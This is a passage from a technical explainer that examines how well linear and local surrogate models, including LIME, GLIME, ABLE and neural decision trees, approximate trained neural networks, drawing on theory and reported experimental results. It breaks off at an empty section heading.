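The proof uses a sine-like wave that varies along one direction in the input space. If the direction is random, the wave is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen beforehand, so a reasonable number of fixed features can't reproduce it. But the wave is a sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons, up to a constant. If the fixed features could reproduce every neuron, they could also reproduce the wave, so they must fail to reproduce at least one neuron. Gradient-based training can learn single neurons in much the same setting because it adjusts the direction to fit the data.

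This theorem sets a very demanding standard. The weights of the neuron have a combined length of $d^3$, which is a million for 100 features. Unless the neuron is almost always off, its outputs are huge compared with the permitted error, and a model could miss the target while having an $R^2$ very close to 1. By that looser measure, even a plain linear model does fairly well on a typical neuron. If the neuron's constant is zero, its total $z$ is normally distributed around zero, and the best linear fit to $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ has

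$$R^2 = \frac{(1/2)^2}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} \approx 0.73$$

for any number of features. A proof that no simple model comes very close to a network is therefore compatible with a simple model that captures most of its variance.

### What training can reach

The networks in these separation results were all designed by hand, but surrogates have to copy trained networks. Training typically uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that training can't find the most extreme examples, because simpler models must already be able to partly approximate anything gradient descent can learn.

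Their notion of partial reach is *weak approximation*. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, they score a prediction $\hat y$ by the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - y\hat y)$, so a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of exactly 1. A class of models weakly approximates a family of targets, indexed by a size $n$, if it can always get the loss down to

$$1 - \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

for some polynomial $p$. It has to beat the trivial model by a margin that may shrink as $n$ grows, but not exponentially fast.

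Each step of gradient descent depends on how strongly the target correlates with certain functions of the input, one for each weight in the network. With a standard random initialisation, these functions are fairly smooth, so a wide enough three-layer network can approximate them. If no three-layer network correlates noticeably with the target, the deep network's gradient is therefore almost zero, and the network barely improves in any reasonable number of steps. Malach and colleagues apply this to a version of Telgarsky's sawtooth, which a deep network can represent exactly, although gradient descent will not find that network.

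They treat parity separately, with a theorem about *statistical-query* algorithms, which have access only to approximate averages over the data. Almost all known learning algorithms can work this way. Such an algorithm can weakly learn a family of functions if and only if some kernel model of polynomial size weakly approximates the family. Here the family consists of the parities of all possible subsets of $n$ bits, and the learner has to find the subset that determines the labels. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 subsets, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so even a nearly correct subset predicts the labels no better than chance. No kernel model of polynomial size weakly approximates this family, and no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn it.

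This is a good reason not to treat parity over many bits as typical of trained networks. But it gives very little assurance that a linear surrogate will work, for several reasons.

"Weakly" allows a very small advantage. If $n$ is 100 and $p(n) = n^2$, a loss of 0.9999 qualifies, and no one would treat a model with that loss as an explanation. The three-layer networks in the theorem can also be extremely wide. Their permitted width is $2d\,\alpha^d$, where $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. With ten features and $\alpha = 100$, that is $2 \times 10^{21}$ units.

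Neither theorem is about linear models of the original features. For example, suppose the target is the parity of two unknown bits out of 100. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the two bits, up to sign. A kernel model with one feature for each of the 4,950 pairs can represent every such function, so an efficient algorithm can learn them. But a linear surrogate fitted to the 100 bits has an $R^2$ of 0.

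The theorem on gradient descent also assumes exact gradients, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, whereas in practice training uses small samples. Malach and colleagues point out that sampling makes a similar proof much harder, because when each sample is a single example, a suitably built network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm. Their conditions on the initialisation don't cover ReLU networks, although they expect an extension is possible. The results also don't apply to Eldan and Shamir's function of distance, which shallow networks seem able to approximate weakly.

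### The linear phase of training

Experiments on trained networks are more encouraging for linear surrogates, at least early in training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, followed networks through training on four tasks with two classes each:

- telling the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 (MNIST)
- telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs
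- telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five
- predicting the sign of a linear function plus a sine wave, with 100 features

At each stage they asked how much of the network's success a linear classifier could account for. Let $F$ be the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the true label. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ measures how much $F$ reveals about $Y$, and $I(F;Y \mid L)$ measures how much $F$ still reveals to someone who already knows $L$. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains:

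$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

If the network's predictions add nothing to the linear classifier's, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains everything.

In the first phase of training, until the network became as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained most of the network's performance. At the end of that phase, the explained share $\mu / I(F;Y)$ was between 0.74 and 0.80 on all four tasks. To test whether any two fairly accurate classifiers would agree this much, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with one that was equally informative about the label but made its errors at random. The share fell to between 0.02 and 0.52. It remained highest for the digits, so the evidence for a specifically linear phase is weakest on that task.

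After the first phase, $\mu$ levelled off while the network kept improving. The network retained the linear part even when training continued until it fitted every training example. Its later improvement came from nonlinear additions, so the linear classifier explained about as much as before in absolute terms but a falling share of the network's performance.

These figures are not quite fidelity scores, because on three of the tasks the linear classifier learned from the true labels rather than the network's outputs, and $\mu$ measures only what helps to predict the true label. A linear classifier that explains the network's predictions on the data need not resemble the network's decision boundary elsewhere. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network trained on points close to a line soon had a strongly curved boundary away from the data.

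Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, later proved that the linear phase occurs in networks with one hidden layer. They trained the network and a particular linear model side by side by gradient descent. If the features are suitably independent and the network is somewhat wider than the number of features $d$, the two models give nearly the same outputs for a number of steps proportional to $d \log d$. If the output layer is also trained, the linear model needs the length of the input vector as an extra feature. For well-behaved data, this is enough steps for the linear model to get close to its optimum.

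The gap between the two models shrinks as the number of features grows. With many independent features, all inputs have nearly the same length, and any two are nearly at right angles. Early training depends on the inputs mainly through these lengths and angles, which vary so little that the network's nonlinear response is almost linear over their range. High dimension therefore helps the linear model match the network in this setting, but only early in training and for typical inputs.

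Hu and colleagues also tested deeper networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos of cats and horses, each shrunk to 192 features. Two networks with four hidden layers had almost the same test loss as the linear model for the first 1,000 steps, then began to learn what the linear model could not.

*Murmurations, Mestre--Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (2026) approximates a network's scores with weighted sums of its inputs. In the first three passes through the training data, the median error was at most 2.4% of the gap between the highest and lowest class scores, and the sums gave the same class as the network for all 1,000 curves in the sample. The fit got worse as training continued. Because the weights were computed separately for each curve, this is weaker evidence that one set of weights could approximate the network on all inputs.

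### What remains linear after training

People normally want to explain a finished network, and by then the linear phase is long over. How well a linear surrogate can do at that point depends on how much better the network is than the best linear classifier for the task. Suppose the network is right on a share $a$ of inputs and a surrogate agrees with it on a share $q$. The surrogate is right whenever it agrees with a correct prediction, so its own accuracy is at least $q - (1 - a)$. That can't exceed the accuracy $\ell$ of the best linear classifier, and therefore

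$$q \le \ell + (1 - a)$$

The table applies this bound to the linear accuracies that Nakkiran and colleagues give for their four tasks.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Highest possible agreement with a network that is 90% accurate | Same, for a 99% accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| Linear function plus sine wave | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Animals or vehicles | 75% | 85% | 76% |
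| First or last five CIFAR-10 classes | 58% | 68% | 59% |

The last task is hard for a linear classifier because it separates similar things, putting cats and dogs in different groups, and likewise cars and trucks. An 18-layer network reached more than 90% accuracy on it in 2019, so no linear surrogate could have agreed with that network on more than about 68% of the images, compared with 50% for random guessing. If errors are evenly spread over the two classes, a classifier with 58% accuracy can explain at most about 3.5% of the success of one with 90%, measured by mutual information. Both limits are lower for more accurate networks, because the best linear accuracy depends only on the data.

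On easier data, simple formulas can still capture much more of the network. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and computed the best linear and quadratic approximations to it during training. They measured the fit on random inputs that imitate the digits. The linear fit began to worsen sharply between 500 and 1,000 steps, roughly one pass through the training images, and kept worsening until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit hardly changed over that period and still explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs at the end of training.

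So most of what the linear model missed in this network came from products of pairs of pixels. But a quadratic formula is harder to read. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, it has 307,720 squares and products for each of the ten classes, and Belrose and Rigg had to break these down into a few dominant patterns to interpret them.

Their linear approximation fits the network poorly, but it depends on only ten directions in the space of images, and the network relies on these directions too. When Belrose and Rigg removed the four most important ones from every test image, the network's accuracy dropped below 50%. When they removed all ten, its accuracy was close to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

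How much a linear surrogate captures thus varies between trained networks. Eshbaugh similarly found linear fits with an $R^2$ of 0.92 for a network that predicts medical costs and about 0 for one that had learned $x \sin x$. A linear surrogate can fail completely, as it does for parity, but for networks trained on real data the failure is usually partial. The surrogate tends to capture what the network learned first and miss what it learned later, even though the later learning is the reason for using a deep network.

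## Does a linear surrogate work near a single input?

A local surrogate avoids the compromise between distant regions that limits a global one. A linear surrogate can closely match almost any network if the neighbourhood around its input is small enough. In practice, people use much larger neighbourhoods, where the measured fits range from nearly perfect to nearly worthless. The choice of samples seems to matter at least as much as whether the surrogate is linear.

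### Close enough, a network is linear

The case for local surrogates comes from elementary calculus. Near an input $x$, a smooth function changes by roughly its gradient times the step $\delta$:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

Halving the step away from the input cuts the linear surrogate's error to about a quarter. A ReLU network's score is exactly linear within an activation region, so the surrogate has no error until the step crosses the region's boundary. Inside the region, the weights of the exact linear formula are the network's derivatives, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) points out, and OpenBox can extract them.

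Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, worked out how far this exactness extends. If unit $j$ has the total $z_j$ at the input $x$, its crease is at a distance of $|z_j|$ divided by the length of the gradient of $z_j$, provided no other unit switches first. The formula therefore holds everywhere within the radius

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert}$$

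In Knauth's toy network, the crease closest to the input (2, 1) is the one for $u_2$. At that input, $u_2$ has a total of −3 and a gradient of length 4, so the radius is 3/4 = 0.75.

In a network trained on MNIST, the median radius over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006, and each image was in its own region. In the median image, any single pixel could change by 0.0053 without changing the formula. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than one step on the usual scale of 256 greys, which is about 0.004. Lee and colleagues then trained networks to keep the boundaries between regions away from the data. This raised the median radius to 0.009 at the same accuracy, and to 0.03 with accuracy one percentage point lower, but the 10,000 images still fell into 8,523 regions.

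LIME greys out whole patches of an image, so its samples are far outside the input's activation region. A linear surrogate can still do well there if the formula changes little from one region to the next. But its $R^2$ may be low even in a tiny neighbourhood. Suppose that a single feature moves by $u$, spread evenly between $-r$ and $r$, and that the output changes by $au + bu^2$. The best linear fit then has

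$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{4b^2r^2}{15a^2}}$$

For the function $x^2$ around $x = 1$, where $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, this gives an $R^2$ of 0.94 at a radius of 1 and 0.38 at a radius of 5. Around $x = 0$, the slope $a$ is zero, so $R^2$ is 0 at every radius, however small the errors are. $R^2$ can therefore be poor at a peak or valley of the network's output even when the surrogate is almost exactly right.

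### What a small neighbourhood costs

Shrinking the neighbourhood improves the surrogate's fit, but its description then covers fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage. When two surrogates are equally faithful and simple, the researchers prefer the one with more coverage because its description generalises further.

Their main example is a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They drew 2,000 points at random from a circle around one input and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The regression agreed better with the network in smaller circles, but the first feature's coefficient also changed sign, from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones. Whether raising that feature appeared to make the class more or less likely therefore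 depended on the radius, though each answer was right within its own circle.

A smaller neighbourhood can also allow a simpler surrogate instead of a more faithful one. On a diabetes dataset, surrogates for smaller neighbourhoods generally needed fewer features to reach a given accuracy. In another test, decision trees with no size limit were smaller when the neighbourhood shrank.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, varied the width of the neighbourhood on five real datasets with 9 to 32 features. One of their targets was a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units. They compared three local methods:

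- LIME
- LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from a ball around the input
- HF-LIME, their own method, which samples like LEMON but fits a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x_j - t)$, so that the surrogate can bend

The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting the network's probabilities, averaged over the five datasets. An error of 0.25 means the surrogate is typically off by about 25 percentage points.

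| Width of neighbourhood | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| LIME's default (2.25 to 4.24) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4.0 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The error increases partly because a network's output hardly varies over a very small neighbourhood, where even a constant would have a small error. But at LIME's default width, both of the better methods are off by about a quarter of the probability scale. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a neighbourhood this wide is not truly local.

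LIME's error at that width is 0.57. Always answering 0.5 would do better, because that answer can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The test points probably spread out further than LIME's samples, so its linear formula gives values well above 1 or below 0. LEMON is therefore the fairer example of what a linear surrogate can do.

### Linear LIME on a four-layer network

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, makes the strongest claim against linear local surrogates. They trained a network with four hidden layers (512, 256, 128 and 64 units) on each of eight tabular datasets, then fitted three kinds of surrogate around individual inputs: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree, and a *neural decision tree*.

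A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree. Each hard test, such as whether feature $x_j$ is at least $\alpha$, then becomes a function, $\tanh(\gamma(x_j - \alpha))$, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With a large $\gamma$, the function is nearly as abrupt as the original test. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used $\gamma = 1$, so a feature value one unit above the threshold gives only 0.76. Gradient descent then adjusts all the thresholds together to fit the target network's outputs.

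They also compared the neural tree with ten other versions of LIME, most of which keep a linear surrogate and change the sampling or the weights. The table includes GLIME, the best known of these. All values are $R^2$ on perturbed samples around the input.

| Dataset | Features | Linear LIME | GLIME (linear) | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
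| California Housing | 8 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ames Housing | 80 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Standard linear LIME explains less than 40% of the variance on four of the eight datasets. The neural tree beats it on every dataset except Ames Housing.

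Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested the surrogates after adding hidden layers to the target network. The linear surrogate deteriorated the most, with an $R^2$ that was often below 0.2 and sometimes close to zero once the network had three or more hidden layers. The ordinary tree levelled off or got worse after two or three layers, while the neural tree held up. They concluded that linear models are "fundamentally incapable" of approximating the boundaries of deep networks.

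Their main results do not support such a strong conclusion. The network they test has four hidden layers, yet linear LIME never scores below 0.24 and reaches almost 0.9 on two datasets. Linear models could not reach those scores if they were incapable in principle. Depth may well make a low score more likely, but it doesn't determine the score by itself.

The number of features doesn't determine whether a linear surrogate works near a single input either. Linear LIME scores 0.865 on Ames Housing, which has 80 features, and 0.297 on California Housing, which has eight. Across the eight datasets, the correlation between its score and the number of features is 0.09, although eight datasets are too few for a reliable estimate.

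The shape of the function better explains the results on the two housing datasets. Two of California Housing's features are latitude and longitude, and prices there peak around certain cities instead of rising steadily in one direction. A tree can separate those areas with a few tests, which probably explains its score of 0.89. On Ames Housing, by contrast, the linear model beats both trees. If many features each add a little to the price, a linear formula can express this directly, while a tree needs many steps to approximate each slope. The ten other LIME versions also beat the neural tree on this dataset.

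*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two tasks in energy systems. LIME fitted a fault-detection network well but did poorly on a network that predicts energy use, which depends very nonlinearly on building type.

Linear LIME produced consistent coefficients even when it fit poorly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the procedure with fresh random samples and compared the lists of coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. On Digits, the linear surrogate scored 0.98 but explained only 24% of the variance, while the neural tree scored 0.82 and explained 58%. Getting the same answer from several runs of LIME is therefore little evidence that the answer is right.

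The linear coefficients were also nearly the same from one input to the next. This would happen if they mostly reflected how the network behaves across the whole dataset, which is likely given how LIME draws its samples.

### How LIME's samples miss the neighbourhood

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of LIME's trouble to its sampling. For an image, LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, so a typical sample is missing about half the image. On ImageNet photographs, the distance between a sample and the original was about 0.7 times the original's norm. We would expect this ratio if the removed patches are set to zero (black), because removing half of the squared norm moves the image by $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$ times its norm.

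LIME tries to correct for this by giving distant samples less weight. In Tan and colleagues' formulation, a sample with $k$ missing patches gets the weight $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$, and the default width for images is $\sigma = 0.25$. For an image with 20 patches, the weights are as follows:

| Missing patches | Weight | Share of samples with this many missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
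| 1 | about $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 52,429 |
| 10 | about $10^{-70}$ | about 1 in 6 |

A few thousand samples will usually include none with fewer than two patches missing, so almost all of them get a weight near zero. LIME also adds a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and when the weighted errors are this small, the penalty dominates the fit and makes the surrogate nearly constant. Accordingly, Tan and colleagues measured an $R^2$ close to zero at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5. A surrogate can score this low even when the network is fairly linear near the input, because the fit uses very little information from that region.

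GLIME changes where samples are drawn instead of reweighting them. One version keeps each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is 73% at $\sigma = 1$. With unlimited samples, this version would give the same surrogate as LIME, but it gets close to that surrogate with far fewer samples than LIME needs. At the default width, its explanations were stable with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's lists of the 20 most important patches still differed widely between runs with 2,000. Another version adds a little random noise to the input instead of deleting patches. On 100 ImageNet photographs, GLIME's $R^2$ was consistently higher than LIME's, although both used linear surrogates.

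Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's results also support this. GLIME beats linear LIME on all eight of their datasets, but it beats the ordinary tree on only six and the neural tree on two. The average $R^2$ is 0.51 for linear LIME, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree. Better sampling alone therefore closes nearly two thirds of the gap between linear LIME and the neural tree. If each method was scored on its own samples, as is common in this field, some of GLIME's advantage may come from having an easier neighbourhood to fit.

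Shrestha and colleagues avoided that problem by testing all their methods on the same 50,000 points around each input. For the neural networks, the average error over all datasets and widths was 0.36 with LIME, 0.18 with LEMON's sampling and 0.15 with HF-LIME, which combines that sampling with a nonlinear surrogate. The widest neighbourhoods inflate LIME's average, but changing the sampling reduces error more than changing the surrogate at every width except 1.0, where the two changes help about equally on average. Their main result, that HF-LIME has 32% less error than LEMON, also covers random forests and another simple classifier. For the neural networks alone, HF-LIME reduces average error by about 17%.

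A more flexible surrogate helps. *SymTorch* (2026) reports much closer local fits on eight tabular datasets from searching for a short nonlinear formula instead of fitting a linear one. But we can't tell from a low score for linear LIME how much of the error comes from linearity unless the samples used to fit it are good.

### Fitting at the boundary instead

Even with good samples around the input, a surrogate may not provide the information people need. A rejected loan applicant may not care what would lower the predicted probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61. They want to know what would change the decision, and that depends on the network's behaviour at the decision boundary, which may be some distance from the input.

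In Knauth's toy network, the score is exactly $x_1 + 4x_2 + 2$ everywhere within 0.75 of the input (2, 1). A linear surrogate fitted to the score there has an $R^2$ of 1 and gives the second feature four times the weight of the first. Lowering the first feature by 1.5 is enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no", because the path crosses two creases and the score then drops much faster. The surrogate implies that the first feature would have to fall by 8.

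The nearest point to (2, 1) on the boundary is about (0.96, 0.31), where the formula is $6x_1 + 4x_2 - 7$ and the first feature has the larger weight. A surrogate fitted around that point would describe how to change the answer, but it would be wrong about the effect of small changes at (2, 1).

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this second purpose in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*.

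1. Pick the training examples closest to the input that the classifier puts in the opposite class.
2. On the line from the input to each of these, repeatedly halve the stretch that contains the switch between classes. This locates a boundary point without a search through the whole input space.
3. Keep the boundary point closest to the input, and generate samples around it on both sides.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the classes that the classifier assigns to these samples.

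For images, they ran the search inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from that list. The surrogate's features were human-labelled attributes, such as petal length or whether a face is smiling.

They tested the method on artificial pictures of flowers, whose true classes depended on two linear rules about the flower's shape and colour. A convolutional network classified them with almost 99% accuracy. Over 50 test pictures, the boundary surrogate agreed with the network on 97.0% of its samples, while a version of LIME adapted to the same attributes explained only 21.7% of the variance in the network's probabilities. For photographs of celebrities, the surrogate's agreement was 97.3% and the adapted LIME explained 32.7% of the variance.

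The large gap between the two scores is hard to interpret because the boundary method's score is agreement and LIME's is $R^2$. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also calculated each score on that method's own samples. A surrogate can have perfect agreement and a low $R^2$, as Surrogate B did in the five-input example.

They also compared the two methods by how far an input must move in the direction the surrogate recommends before the network changes its answer. For the flowers, the average distance was 0.6 with the boundary surrogate and 1.0 with LIME, and the boundary surrogate's coefficients were also much closer to the true rules. For the celebrity photographs, the distances were 2.0 and 2.1, so LIME pointed towards the boundary almost as well despite its low $R^2$.

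Conversely, MAPLE, another local linear method, had an $R^2$ of 0.84 around the inputs of a breast cancer classifier, but for 29% of those inputs, following its recommended direction never reached the boundary. The classifier was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but the argument does not depend on the type of model being explained. In a similar test on heart disease data, the number of major vessels counted strongly towards heart disease for one patient in the boundary surrogate and strongly against it in LIME.

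*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial attacks to find the boundary. It samples points near the input and changes each one just enough to make the network switch class, then changes the result just enough to make it switch back. The boundary lies between the two altered points in each pair, and a logistic regression fitted to the pairs is the surrogate. If the input is far from the boundary, ordinary samples may all belong to one class, so very different linear classifiers can fit them equally well. The pairs remove this ambiguity because they include points on both sides of the boundary.

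Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 networks, three for each of six tabular datasets. Its best version had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. Some version of ABLE came first on 16 of the 18 networks. The largest gap was on a plain network for Covertype, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026.

These are impressive scores for a linear surrogate, but the comparison favours ABLE because Khadka and colleagues scored it on points within 0.2 of the input, and scored each of the other methods on points from its own neighbourhood. With Covertype's 54 features, LIME's default width is about 5.5. ABLE's average score fell only slightly, from 0.908 to 0.890, when its radius grew from 0.2 to 1.0, but even that radius is far smaller than LIME's default width.

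The experiments also disagree about the older methods. GLIME did no better than LIME on average in Khadka and colleagues' tests, but beat it on all eight datasets in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's. On Covertype, LIME scored 0.026 in one study, which used a network with two hidden layers, and 0.362 in the other, which used a network with four. Greater depth therefore can't explain the lower score.

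## Why do many input features make the problem harder?

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 features. A linear surrogate with that many features needs a huge number of samples, and even samples meant to be nearby are far from the input. Small interactions between features add up, and most altered images don't look like real photographs. Grouping pixels into patches is the usual remedy and solves some of these problems, but the surrogate then describes the effects of patches instead of individual pixels.

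### Too few samples

A linear model of $d$ features has $d + 1$ coefficients, one per feature plus a constant. It can exactly match any outputs, even random numbers, at $d + 1$ points in *general position*, which for two features means that no three points lie on a line. LIME's documentation gives a default sample size of 1,000 for images. Infinitely many linear models with one coefficient per pixel value would fit 1,000 altered photographs perfectly.

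Matching classes is easier still. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the ways a hyperplane can split $n$ points in general position into two labelled classes:

$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

There are $2^n$ possible labellings in total. With two features, the counts are as follows:

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings a line can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
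| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 0.04% |

For any $d$, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can produce is 100% up to $d + 1$ points and exactly 50% at $2(d + 1)$. For the photograph, those limits are 150,529 and 301,058 samples. With 1% more samples than the second limit, a hyperplane can produce only about one labelling in 40 million. Since 100,000 altered photographs fall below the first limit, a hyperplane could match their labels even if they were assigned by coin toss. A linear surrogate that agrees with a network on all of them is therefore no evidence that the network is close to linear.

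Even if the network's score is linear in the pixels, a linear surrogate fitted to too few samples predicts new ones poorly. Suppose we fit the surrogate to $n$ noisy copies of the photograph, choosing the smallest weights that match every output. The samples determine the network's weights along only $n$ of the $d$ directions, so the average $R^2$ on new samples is $n/d$. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.007, although $R^2$ is 1 on the samples used to fit the surrogate.

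This shortage mainly affects people who can only query the network. Anyone with access to its weights can compute the gradient, which gives all 150,528 slopes at the photograph without any sampling. The Lasso can work with far fewer samples if only a few features matter, but image classifiers usually depend on many pixels.

### Nearby samples are far away

Suppose we add independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each of an input's $d$ features. The squared distance between the noisy sample and the original is a sum of $d$ terms that average $s^2$, so the distance is about $s\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation of this distance is only about $s/\sqrt{2}$, however many features there are.

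If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $s$ is 0.1, the samples lie about 38.8 from the photograph, nearly all of them between 38.6 and 39.0. They form a thin shell around the photograph, and the chance that a sample lands within half the usual distance is less than one in $10^{20{,}000}$. To get samples at a distance of 1, $s$ would have to be 0.0026, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 greys.

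LIME weights samples by closeness, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, but samples on a thin shell hardly differ in their distance $D$. The table shows the effect at $s = 0.1$. Its last column compares a sample one standard deviation closer than average with a sample at the average distance.

| Kernel width | Weight of an average sample | Advantage of the closer sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{-654}$ | 242 times |
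| 10 | 0.0000003 | 5.6% |
| 38.8 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| 291 | 0.98 | 0.006% |

At a width of 1, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds every weight to zero. Rescaling the weights would not help much, because a handful of samples would then dominate the fit. At large widths, the kernel weights all samples almost equally. No width can produce a close neighbourhood, because none of the samples are close to the input being explained.

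*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the average weight for normally distributed samples. If the kernel is as wide as the spread of each feature and the input is at the centre of the data, the average weight is $2^{-d/2}$, which is 1/32 for ten features and about 1/134,000,000 for 54. DEEL-AI, which publishes another implementation of LIME, warns users to adjust the kernel width to the input size because otherwise all similarities will be close to 0.

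LIME's default width for tabular data, $0.75\sqrt{d}$, already includes this adjustment. It grows at the same rate as the distances, so the weights become nearly equal instead of vanishing.

### What LIME computes on tabular data

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the effect of these nearly equal weights. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into quartiles. To generate a sample, it picks a random quartile for each feature, then a random value within that quartile. Each of the surrogate's features is 1 if the sample falls in the same quartile as the input and 0 otherwise. A sample whose quartiles differ from the input's in $k$ features gets the weight $\exp(-k/2\sigma^2)$.

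For any one feature, a quarter of LIME's samples fall in the same quartile as the input. At the default kernel width, weighting the samples raises that share to only about 27% with eight features and 25.2% with 80. With ten features, only about one sample in a million matches the input's quartile on every feature, and LIME draws 5,000 samples.

If the weights are exactly equal and there are many samples, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

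$$\beta_j = \frac{4}{3}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the input's quartile}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr)$$

Both averages cover the full range of every other feature, so with many features, the "local" surrogate mostly describes how the network behaves across the whole dataset. Two inputs whose features all fall in the same quartiles get the same explanation, apart from random noise.

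These coefficients are easy to misread as slopes. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg assumed that the target itself is linear, with slope $a_j$ for feature $j$, and weighted samples by their ordinary distance from the input. They derived that the coefficient for feature $j$ amounts to $a_j$ times a difference, the feature's weighted average inside the input's quartile minus its weighted average outside. If the input is in the lowest quartile, that difference is negative, so a feature that raises the output gets a negative coefficient.

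The formula gives a coefficient of zero to features that don't affect the target, but it can also give zero to important features, so a linear surrogate fitted this way can misrepresent even a linear model. For the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight irrelevant features, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero. This can happen because a middle quartile has values on both sides of it, so at some widths the average inside can equal the average outside.

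### Small interactions add up

More features also leave more room for curvature. Suppose each feature has its own linear effect on the output and each pair of features also interacts, so that the output includes a multiple of their product. If a typical interaction is $\varepsilon$ times as large as a typical individual effect, and the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best linear surrogate has

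$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon^2 (d-1)/2}$$

With $d$ features, there are $d$ individual effects but $d(d-1)/2$ pairwise interactions, so as $d$ grows, the interactions eventually account for most of the variance in the output. If each interaction is only 1% as large as an individual effect, a linear model's $R^2$ is 0.9996 for ten features, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.12 for 150,528. This example assumes that all pairs interact equally, but in a real network some pairs will interact far more than others.

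The obvious fix is to add the interactions to the surrogate. For the photograph, there are

$$\frac{150{,}528 \times 150{,}527}{2} \approx 11.3 \text{ billion}$$

pairs, each with its own coefficient. Inception V3, a well-known image classifier, has about 24 million parameters, so the "simple" surrogate would be more than 400 times as large as the network. Fitting it without further assumptions would also take at least 11.3 billion queries.

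### Inputs that never occur

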